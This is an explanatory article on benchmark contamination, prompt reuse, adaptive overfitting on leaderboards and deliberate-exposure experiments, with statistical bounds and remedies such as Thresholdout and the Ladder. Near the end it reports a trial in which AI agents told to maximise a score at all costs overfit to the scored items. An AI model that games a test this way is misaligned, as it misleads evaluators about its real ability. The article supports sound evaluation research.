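# Benchmark contamination and prompt reuse in AI evaluation, and the use of unseen prompts to prevent them

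## How test prompts reach a model before the test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Language models are programs that write text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each item in a language-model benchmark contains a prompt, which is the question or instruction that the evaluator gives the model, and usually a reference answer or a set of responses to compare. The model's response is called a completion. Benchmark contamination occurs when test material, or information specific to it, reaches a model in a way that lets the model score higher without the ability that the test measures. Evaluators often build new tests from the prompts of old ones. This prompt reuse makes contamination more likely because the old prompts have had time to spread through public datasets.

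### What a score estimates

People who read a benchmark score usually want to know how the model will do on similar questions outside the benchmark. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguished two quantities in its *New Report*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed list of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of questions that resemble them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, also treats the items of any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items.

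A sample of problems supports conclusions about all such problems only if the model's training did not depend on which ones the evaluator drew. Suppose that a model can solve 60% of all school arithmetic problems and that a benchmark samples 1,000 of them. If none of the 1,000 were in the model's training data, its expected score is 60%. If 300 were there with their answers, and the model reproduces those answers every time, its expected score rises to 72% (300 + 0.6 × 700 = 720 correct answers). A test of 10,000 problems with the same share of exposed problems would also have an expected score of 72%, with a narrower margin of error around the wrong figure. Evaluators therefore need held-out prompts, which they deliberately keep out of training for use in tests.

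### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers train a language model in stages, and test material can enter at each of them. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most text, much of it from the web. It adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each next token in that text. The web crawl may collect benchmarks posted on public websites, or forum threads that quote benchmark items.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment that gave base models (models straight out of pretraining) a few items from a benchmark and let them continue the text. Some wrote out other items from the same benchmark, with their answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA with their answers. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and 0%, so training on the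 web does not inevitably cause contamination on this scale.

Supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, comes next. The developer collects prompts with good completions and trains the model to make those completions more probable. People who compile this data often take prompts from public collections, some of which share items with tests. Chat logs are another source. When someone tries out a benchmark on a hosted chatbot, the benchmark's prompts enter the developer's logs, and the developer may later train on them.

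Contamination from an early stage can also stay hidden until a later one. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of two public test sets, one of arithmetic and one of programming, near the start of a further 25 billion tokens of pretraining. The models' scores rose sharply, then fell until they were almost the same as those of uncontaminated versions. After further training of both versions on clean data, the contaminated models scored more than two percentage points higher in nearly every case. The models were small, with at most four billion parameters, and the error bars leave out variation between training runs, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Still, a base model may have trained on a test even if its score shows no advantage.

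### Preference pairs and reward models

Many requests have no single right answer, but some answers are better than others. Developers therefore collect preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two completions, one of which a person or a model has marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For example, the prompt might be "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty." The chosen completion might explain that rivers wash salt out of rocks and carry it to the sea, where the water evaporates and the salt stays behind. The rejected one might give the same facts in the vocabulary of a chemistry lecture.

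A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any completion a single number for quality. The usual formula for turning two of these numbers into a probability comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If completions A and B to the same prompt have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

With rewards of 2 and 1, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Training changes the reward model so the choices in the data become more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the chosen completion. Here, that is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

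Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%. If earlier training raised the reward of every completion to the sea-salt prompt by the same amount, the result on that prompt would therefore not change. Exposure to a prompt helps a reward model only if its training carried some information about which completions to that prompt win.

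Preference benchmarks use preferences between completions to test reward models and chat models. To test a reward model, evaluators give it preference pairs without the labels and count how often it gives the chosen completion the higher reward. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two early preference benchmarks for chat models, use a judge model instead of human raters because it costs less. A judge model is a language model that grades or compares other models' completions. Chat leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank models by the votes of visitors, who write a prompt, read two models' completions and pick the better one.

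### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Test prompts can reach a model through reinforcement learning, even if the training data has no example responses to copy. The model writes its own completions, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them, so the data may contain only prompts and a means of scoring. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with pretraining and fine-tuning, which raise the probability of text already in the data. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever earns a reward, which may be as simple as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If the data includes a test prompt, the model gets many graded attempts at a question it will later be tested on.

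The datasets for this stage can be small, which gives each stray test prompt more weight. In the textbook's description of Tülu 3, a family of open models, instruction tuning used about a million examples and reinforcement learning used about ten thousand prompts. A hundred test prompts would make up 0.01% of the larger set and 1% of the smaller one.

Test prompts can also reach a model indirectly through synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) separates direct contamination, where the model itself trained on the source of a test problem, from indirect contamination, where the model that wrote the training data had trained on that source and passed on what it memorised. To check for contamination, the paper compares the gains from reinforcement learning on two sets of problems adapted from public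 sources (5.6 and 5.9 points) with the gain on a private test (5.7 points). The nearly equal gains are good evidence that contamination did not produce them, but they leave open whether it had already raised the models' starting scores.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, deliberately created indirect contamination. They trained a "teacher" model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and had it answer unrelated everyday instructions. A small "student" model trained on those answers rose from 26.3% to 31.3% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the same questions. With a teacher that had not trained on GPQA, the student stayed at 26.3%. GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions, so the student gained ten questions from a score close to guessing. The student also improved when the teacher wrote only number sequences, but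 a teacher that had not seen GPQA produced more than half of that gain, so the evidence that number sequences pass on contamination is weak. The number sequences made a much larger difference on another science test, ARC-Challenge, but that teacher had trained only on the official practice questions, so no test material had leaked.

The practical difficulty is that a developer can search the student's training data for GPQA questions and find none.

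### Degrees of exposure

Training data can overlap with a test item to different degrees. For the sea-salt prompt they look like this:

| What the training data contains | Example |
|---|---|
| The prompt only | "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty," alone or with a newly written completion |
| The prompt with its answer | The prompt and the benchmark's own reference answer |
| The prompt with its preference label | The prompt, the test's two completions and the mark that shows which one won |
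| A paraphrase | "How would you tell a child where the salt in seawater comes from?" |
| Similar material from the same source | "Explain to a ten-year-old why leaves turn brown," from the same list of prompts, or the encyclopedia article that the test's author consulted |

Test prompts commonly reach a model without the test's answers. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a typical case, in which researchers searched 12,999 training prompts, found 27 that matched two tests of creative and practical writing, and removed them before training. The developers of Tülu 3 compared only prompts when they searched their data for test material because, according to *Tulu 3* (2024), compilers of training data often keep a prompt and have a model write a new completion. For an arithmetic problem, the new completion may well contain the same answer as the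 test. The sea-salt prompt has no fixed answer to leak, but a good new explanation could prepare a model for the judge about as well as the reference answer would.

Exposure is more serious when it includes a preference label, at least for a reward model, because the label is what the reward model has to predict.

Cleaning training data by searching for n-gram matches, runs of n consecutive words that two texts share, can miss paraphrases. The two versions of the sea-salt question, for example, have hardly a word in common. Altered copies can still raise scores. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model theory, cites experiments in which masked or noisy versions of test examples helped almost as much as clean data from the same domain. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) extends the scale of similarity beyond exact copies and paraphrases to problems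 on a similar topic, and then to text that only follows the same pattern of reasoning.

Along that scale, contamination gradually becomes ordinary learning. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) draw one of the boundaries by asking whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. Secrecy would have prevented exposure to a paraphrase of an item, but not to the document the item was based on. In their example, the questions in a private medical benchmark were written from published case reports. The questions never leaked, but a model may have trained on the reports and so be able to recall the diagnosis without working it out.

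Whether such exposure counts as contamination depends on what the score is supposed to show. A model that has practised on hundreds of explanations for children has learned to explain things to children, so a higher score on a test of that skill is valid. But if the evaluator presents the same score as evidence that the model can adapt to any audience, the practice has inflated it.

### Reused, held-out, unseen and private prompts

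"Prompt reuse" covers two practices. One is building a new evaluation from the prompts of earlier evaluations or public datasets. Among the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 42.6% took at least some of their data from existing benchmarks, and 7.7% used only tasks from existing benchmarks. The other practice is scoring models repeatedly on the same prompts. For example, a team might test twenty versions of its model on one benchmark and release the version with the best score. Although no test prompt has entered the training data, the team has used the test results to choose the model, so part of the winning version's lead may be luck with those particular prompts. Bean and colleagues expect the same effect across a field when researchers keep the methods that do well on a popular benchmark and drop the rest.

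A "held-out" prompt is one that a particular developer has chosen not to train on. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" kept the test questions of GSM8K, its set of school arithmetic problems, out of its own training and then published them, so other developers have been free to train on them ever since. "Unseen" is a stronger term, for prompts that appear, as far as the evaluator can tell, in no training data and no earlier evaluation. The qualification is necessary because most developers do not publish their training data.

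A private test set consists of held-out prompts that the evaluator never publishes. NIST started a programme of this kind in July 2026. Developers submit models for testing on data that they cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Keeping prompts private does not guarantee that they are unseen, because the evaluator could have copied them from an old exam.

Reuse and exposure come together when several teams draw on the same public data. Suppose that a volunteer writes the sea-salt prompt for an instruction dataset. The makers of a chat test want realistic prompts and copy it. Another team, which wants to test reward models, takes the prompt from the chat test together with two models' completions and marks the better one. Meanwhile a company that needs preference training data goes back to the instruction dataset, has several models answer the prompt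 afresh and asks a judge model to pick the best answer. The prompt has now travelled along two paths:

- instruction dataset → chat test → reward-model test
- instruction dataset → preference training data → reward model that takes the test

In this case, the reward model has learned from judgements about the same prompt that the evaluators use to test it, even though each team could truthfully say it did not train on a test set.

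AlpacaEval took all 805 of its prompts from earlier evaluations. *How Far Can Camels Go* (2023) lists 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's tests of helpfulness and 80 from Vicuna. Several of these projects also released training data. AlpacaEval in turn supplied prompts for RewardBench, a reward-model test introduced by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024).

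This kind of overlap also makes it harder to tell whether a reward-model test is useful. Developers want a reward model that will help them produce a better chat model, and they check the finished chat model with a separate test, called a downstream evaluation. If the two tests share prompts, their scores may correlate on those prompts but not on others. Partly because of this risk, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly unseen prompts.

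## What statistical theory says about reusing a test

Even if every prompt is unseen, a test score has a margin of error because it comes from a limited sample of prompts. Reusing the test widens that margin by an amount that depends on how developers use the scores they see.

### A test used once

Suppose that an evaluator draws n items independently from a large population of similar items and gives them to a model whose developers knew nothing about the draw. The model earns between 0 and 1 on each item, and its true score is the average it would earn over the whole population. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how far apart the two scores are likely to be:

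P(|test score − true score| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items, so ε = √(3.69 / 3,730) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. The bound is conservative because it holds for any model. For a model that answers about 75% of items correctly, the usual normal approximation gives 2.0 points.

Those figures treat the 1,865 items as one pool, but the published score is the plain average of six domain scores, according to Malik and colleagues. The domains range from 102 to 495 items, so each item in a small domain counts for more, which raises the margin to about 3.8 points. The margin for just the 160 items on following precise instructions is 10.7 points.

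Testing more models widens the margin of error only slightly if their developers finish them before anyone sees a score. The chance that at least one of k scores is off by more than ε is at most k times the limit for a single score, so the right-hand side becomes 2k exp(−2ε²n). The margin is 4.7 points for 100 models and 5.9 for 10,000.

### When developers respond to scores

Hoeffding's bound applies only when the model is independent of the test items. A score contains information about those items, and a developer who adjusts the model in response to it builds some of that information into the next version. The resulting inflation of scores is called adaptive overfitting.

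*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how much reusing a test can inflate a score. On a test of 1,865 preference pairs, the attacker would submit 1,000 sets of random guesses, each scoring 50%, give or take a point or so. The attacker would then keep the 500 or so sets that scored above 50% and take their majority vote on each pair. Each of these sets agrees with the labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. The final set of guesses should score about 66% on the test but 50% on any new pairs. If all 1,001 sets had been written down in advance, the margin of error would have been only 5.3 points.

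The final guesses depend on which of the 1,000 sets scored above 50%. The bound would have to cover all 2^1000 possible combinations, because each could produce a different final submission. The error can therefore grow in proportion to √(k/n) when developers respond to scores, compared with √(log k / n) when they fix their models in advance.

People can overfit to a test without intending to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which an analyst tries to predict coin flips from 10,000 columns of random numbers, with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. The analyst kept the columns that correlated with the flips in the same direction in both sets, combined the 500 strongest into one predictor, and measured its accuracy on the held-out examples. The measured accuracy was over 63%, although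 no predictor could average better than 50% on new flips. A developer does much the same when they choose training datasets for their effect on a benchmark and then report the final model's score on that benchmark.

### Limiting what the scores reveal

Both papers propose putting an algorithm between the developer and the test. Dwork and colleagues call theirs Thresholdout, and it makes a "reusable holdout" out of an ordinary held-out set:

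1. The developer asks for a model's accuracy, and the algorithm computes it on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in the simulation), give or take some random noise, the algorithm returns the training figure. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out figure with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
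4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise gives the procedure a property called differential privacy, which means that replacing any one held-out item hardly changes the probability of any answer. The developer therefore learns too little about individual items to fit a model to them. To keep every answer within τ of the truth, except with probability β, the held-out set needs a number of items of the order of

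(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

where m is the number of questions and B is the budget. The first factor is roughly what m questions fixed in advance would need. The second is the price of adaptivity, and it depends mainly on how often the developer overfits. A developer can ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them use up the budget.

In the coin-flip simulation, Thresholdout's reports stayed within about four points of the true values, although its settings were looser than the proof requires. Benchmarks rarely come with a matching training set, but the guarantee also holds if the first estimate comes from another source, such as the developer's own in-house test.

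Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler because it only has to keep the best score accurate. The evaluator chooses a step size, say two points. If a submission beats the best score so far by more than that, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. The displayed score can improve only about 50 times, however many submissions arrive. Someone submitting random guesses cannot tell which ones were slightly better than chance.

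The main results, leaving out constant factors, are:

| Situation | Error with k submissions and n items |
|---|---|
| Models fixed in advance, best possible method | In the worst case, at least √(log k / n) |
| Models adjusted after each score, every score released | In the worst case, at least √(k/n) |
| Models adjusted after each score, Ladder | With high probability, at most (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) |

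When the number of submissions rises from 100 to 1,000, √(k/n) more than triples, but the Ladder's error bound for a 1,865-item test rises by only 6%. The bound is loose, though. If its unspecified constant were 1, it would allow an error of about 19 percentage points for 100 submissions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the bound's dependence on test size from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness.

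Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) obtained more usable error margins in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* by releasing even less information. In their version, the developer learns only whether a submission beat the best so far. If it allows 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories, because the first submission always counts as an improvement and the other six improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 submissions. Hoeffding's bound can cover them all. On a 5,000-item test, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. On a 1,865-item test, the margins are 3.9 and 7.7 points.

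Such sparse feedback doesn't necessarily slow development. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including reward modelling. Agents that received only yes-or-no answers did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores.

All these remedies assume that the evaluator keeps the labels private and does the scoring. If the labels are public, a developer can compute as many exact scores as they like. Even with hidden labels, one participant can open several accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder then needs a test set whose size grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

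Reporting several scores per model also weakens the protection. A reward model that does not improve the average on RewardBench 2 may still be the best choice for someone who cares mostly about safety and mathematics. If users can weight the domains however they like, many more submissions count as a new best, and each one reveals something about the test. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the necessary test size grows with log k for any fixed number of criteria, but with √k once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k.

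Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of routers, programs that send each prompt to one of two models according to a random rule, and combined the promising ones by majority vote. When the leaderboard released the task scores of every router that no earlier submission had clearly beaten, the final router ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out items in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard released only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, so it shows that leaderboards can be exploited but not that ordinary development produces the same effect.

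### The best of several versions

The highest of several scores tends to overstate a model's true level, even if nobody adjusts the model. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions of a model on a chat leaderboard, and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 15 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-rated version should come out about 23 points above its true level. The average gap is 0.56 standard deviations for two versions and 2.51 for 100. A developer who tests many versions privately on Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best gets this kind of advantage.

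Versions of one model tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, which reduces the advantage. If the ten versions' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the advantage halves to about 12 points.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess down to estimate the inflation for a benchmark of the full size. Their estimates for the top model's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

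On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place at 79.2%, a score inflated by an estimated 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Some of those records may have come more from luck than from a better model.

Xu and colleagues point out that keeping the prompts private does not prevent this inflation, because it comes from chance. Scoring the winner again on new prompts removes it, since luck with the old prompts does not carry over.

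### When two tests share prompts

Preference benchmarks raise a further problem when a reward-model test shares prompts with the downstream evaluation, an overlap that Malik and colleagues set out to avoid. To measure how well the two tests agree, researchers take many reward models and use each one to train a chat model or to choose completions by best-of-N sampling (generating N completions and keeping the one the reward model scores highest). They then run the downstream evaluation on the resulting chat models or chosen completions and correlate those scores with the reward models' scores on the reward-model test.

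Suppose some reward models were trained on preference pairs whose prompts appear in both the reward-model test and the downstream test. On those prompts they pick the better completion more often, so they score higher on the reward-model test. They also steer the chat model towards better completions to the same prompts, which raises the downstream score. The two scores rise together even if these reward models are no better than others on any other prompt.

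A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let each reward model's score on a test be the sum of three independent parts: its quality, with a variance of 1 across reward models; the effect of exposure to the shared prompts, also with a variance of 1; and noise, with a variance of 2 and drawn separately for each test. The correlation between the two tests is then

(1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.50

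If the downstream test has fresh prompts, its scores contain only quality and noise. The two tests now have only quality in common, and the correlation falls to

1 / √(4 × 3) = 0.29

If both tests have fresh prompts, their correlation is 1/3 (0.33), compared with 0.50 for the pair with recycled prompts. A researcher who compared these two figures might well prefer the recycled reward-model test, even though its scores correlate less strongly with quality (0.50) than those of the fresh test (0.58).

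The variances here are invented, and nobody can work out the real ones from a leaderboard. Exposure changes the correlation only if it raises some reward models' scores more than others'. Shared prompts can raise the correlation even without contamination, because a reward model that happens to do well on a particular set of prompts will score higher on both tests. A lower correlation with a fresh downstream test therefore doesn't prove exposure, especially since the fresh test may measure somewhat different skills.

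### Worst cases and ordinary practice

The bounds for adaptive reuse describe the most damaging possible series of submissions, and ordinary development seems to do much less harm. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting, and replications of image benchmarks are also fairly reassuring.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Bertran and colleagues propose that successful methods can be described briefly, and a brief description can contain little information about the test. They had one AI agent develop models using test scores, then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the method of at most 32 tokens. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

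This evidence is mostly about single scores. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison on the test set. Such tuning might inflate all the scores but leave the ranking correct.

The assumption that items are independent can also fail. If a benchmark takes many near-identical prompts from one old dataset, 1,865 items may carry only as much information as a few hundred independent ones, and the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

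None of these guarantees applies to a model that has trained on the test items. Thresholdout and the Ladder limit what a developer learns from scores, but a model can memorise the test without using scores. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own guarantee. In a separate trial, they gave the agents direct access to the items used for scoring and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result on those items was more than 10% better than on held-out data. This shows that agents can exploit direct access, but because the trial was designed to provoke overfitting, it provides little evidence of how much accidental exposure raises a score.

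## Experiments that expose models to test material on purpose

Researchers cannot tell from a test score alone how much of it comes from the model having trained on the test. To measure this exposure effect, they train two matching models, one with test material in its training data and one without, and compare their scores on the test.

### Early experiments

Inbal Magar and Roy Schwartz, in *Data Contamination* (2022), split a test set at random and added one half, with its answers, to the pretraining data of a small language model. After fine-tuning the model, they tested it on both halves. Random halves are about equally hard, so a clearly higher score on the exposed half had to come from the model having seen it in pretraining.

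In 2023, Kun Zhou and colleagues gave existing models extra pretraining on benchmarks in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*. The models' scores rose sharply, as Singh (2026) notes in *LeakScale*. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) write in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* that this experiment, like most early ones, did not check whether the models had already trained on those benchmarks.

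In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a model on rephrased test items, which filters that search for matching text tend to miss. The model had only 13 billion parameters, but Angulo and colleagues report that its scores reached the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

### LeakScale

Singh designed LeakScale so that each test item serves as its own comparison. Every task shows the model an arbitrary key and four possible values. A private register assigns one of the values to the key, and nothing in the task reveals which. For example, the task might be to select all records above a threshold, which could be 3, 5, 7 or 9. A program inserts the model's choice into an SQL query or a Python function and runs the result on hidden data. Singh kept a task only if the registered value gave the right output on every hidden dataset and each of the other values failed on at least a quarter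 of them.

The experiment used 2,048 task families, half in SQL and half in Python. Each family contains the original task, a paraphrase, and a structurally changed version with different names for the data fields. All three share the same key and correct value.

For each of two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and each programming language, Singh then proceeded as follows:

1. Divide the 1,024 families into two halves, A and B, matched for type of task and position of the correct answer.
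2. Train one adapter on the correct values for half A and another on those for half B. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed.
3. Give both adapters the same background data and the same amount of training.
4. Test the original model and both adapters on every version of every family, 16 times each.

This produced 589,824 answers. The effect is a family's score with the adapter trained on that family's value, minus its score with the other adapter.

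| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect on original task (points) | Effect on paraphrase | Effect after structural change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

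All twelve 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The paired design rules out easier tasks as the source of the gain, because the same tasks appear on both sides of the comparison. It also rules out fine-tuning in general, because both adapters had equal amounts of it. If adapter A were better than adapter B overall, it would raise the exposed score on half A and the unexposed score on half B, and the two effects would largely cancel out. However, Singh trained only one adapter per half, so the intervals do not include variation between training runs.

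The sizes of the effects do not carry over to ordinary benchmarks. Nobody can work out the correct values, so a model without exposure can only guess, and scores about 25%. If an exposed model recalls the value for a share r of the families and guesses the rest, its score is r + (1 − r) × 25%. Gemma's 35.67% on SQL therefore implies that r is about 14%. If a model could already solve 80% of an ordinary test, recalling a random 14% of the answers would add only 2.8 points, because it would have solved most of the recalled items anyway.

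The exposure was also heavy. Each correct value appeared 32 times in each of two formats during a short round of fine-tuning, whereas a stray test question on the web may appear a few times among trillions of tokens. However, Singh scaled the adapters' influence by factors between 0.28 and 0.44, which probably reduced the effects. These factors differed between the four combinations, as did the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. The larger effect for Gemma on SQL may therefore reflect the settings as much as the model.

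### Number of copies and model size

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text, varying the number of copies of the MATH test they added from 0 to 3,162. MATH has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about the same as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies amount to roughly 2% of the training text.

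A more sensitive measure revealed the effect of a single copy. A model's loss on the reference solutions is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each of their tokens, so a lower loss means that the model is closer to reproducing them. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss to the formula

L = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation spent on pretraining and E is the loss that would remain however large C became. For clean data, E was 3.594. For data with 316 copies of the test, it was 0.035. Almost all the models that had trained on even one copy had a loss below 3.594. If the formula holds at every scale, no amount of training on the clean data would match the effect of one copy on the loss. That is a long extrapolation from five small model sizes, and the lower loss did not lead to more solved problems.

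Much smaller doses are enough when a model only has to choose between given answers. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, scattered questions from seven such benchmarks through the pretraining data of four models. The models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, an amount known as "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model that popularised it. Their accuracy depended on how often each question appeared:

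| Model size (parameters) | Never | 4 times | 12 times | 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

The results probably differ from those on MATH because a model can pick the right option as soon as exposure makes it slightly more probable than the wrong ones. To solve a MATH problem from memory, the model has to reproduce a whole solution.

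Larger models gain more from the same exposure. When Bordt and colleagues trained models on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 points for the 124-million-parameter model and by 20 for the 1.6-billion-parameter one. Kocyigit and colleagues found the same pattern in translation with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Adding test sentences and their reference translations to the training data raised BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with the reference, by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger one.

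### Temperature and answer length

A model that answers from memory must recall the text token by token. If it samples each correct token with 99% probability, it will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time.

In the models of Schaeffer and colleagues, the loss usually fell as a solution went on, because the earlier tokens made the later ones easier to predict. They described the loss at token t as E + A × t^(−α), which gives the probability of reproducing all T tokens as roughly

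P(T) = exp(−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α))

If E is clearly above zero, this probability falls exponentially with length, and the model almost never completes a long solution. If E is close to zero and α is below 1, the probability falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the probability levels off, and the model can recite even very long solutions.

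At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature makes the model more likely to stray from memorised text. Going from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. For the largest model, with 316 copies of the test in its data, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Exposure to the test therefore raises scores more when evaluators sample at temperature 0. A drop at higher temperatures does not prove memorisation, though, because the scores of models with little or no contamination also halved.

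### How exposure fades

Further training on other text can remove much of the effect of exposure to test questions. Bordt and colleagues exposed a 124-million-parameter model to test questions early in pretraining, then continued training it on fresh text. After five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of fresh text, the model had no measurable advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found substantial forgetting, but the effect of 144 repetitions was still statistically significant at the end. It is therefore uncertain whether the effect of so many repetitions ever disappears completely.

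Bordt and colleagues saw the same thing in a larger model, OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They took a partly trained version and trained it on four copies of each of four benchmarks, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. They then continued the original training for 13% of its remaining length, and 87% of the gain disappeared. By then, there was no significant effect on two of the benchmarks, and about 2 points of the gain remained on the other two.

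Fresh text seems to be necessary for the effect of exposure to disappear. When the small model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the effect levelled off above zero.

Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each training step, partly explains this forgetting. If γ is the learning rate and λ the decay setting, each step multiplies the contribution of earlier updates by 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of an update's direct contribution remains after 100,000 steps. By this calculation, OLMo-7B retains almost nothing of the updates from the first 40% of its training. In the experiments, models forgot even faster than weight decay predicts. The calculation is rough because an early update also influences all the later ones.

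The effect of exposure also depends on its timing. In translation experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues, early exposure produced the highest peak in scores, but late exposure had more effect on the finished model. In one case, a spike of about 70 BLEU points shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. Spreading test items evenly through training had the largest final effect, and Bordt and colleagues also found that spaced repetition was the most effective kind. Developers usually shuffle their pretraining data, so copies of a popular test are likely to be spread out. Experiments that concentrate exposure at one early point may therefore make forgetting look more reliable than it is.

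Later training stages can bring back an advantage from contamination that had faded, as they did in experiments by Kocyigit and Yildirim. After supervised fine-tuning, the advantage appeared only on the contaminated tests. After reinforcement learning, a smaller advantage also appeared on related tests that the researchers had kept out of the training data, so some of the gain may have been real ability. In larger models, the gap between contaminated and related arithmetic tests was wider after supervised fine-tuning but narrower after reinforcement learning.

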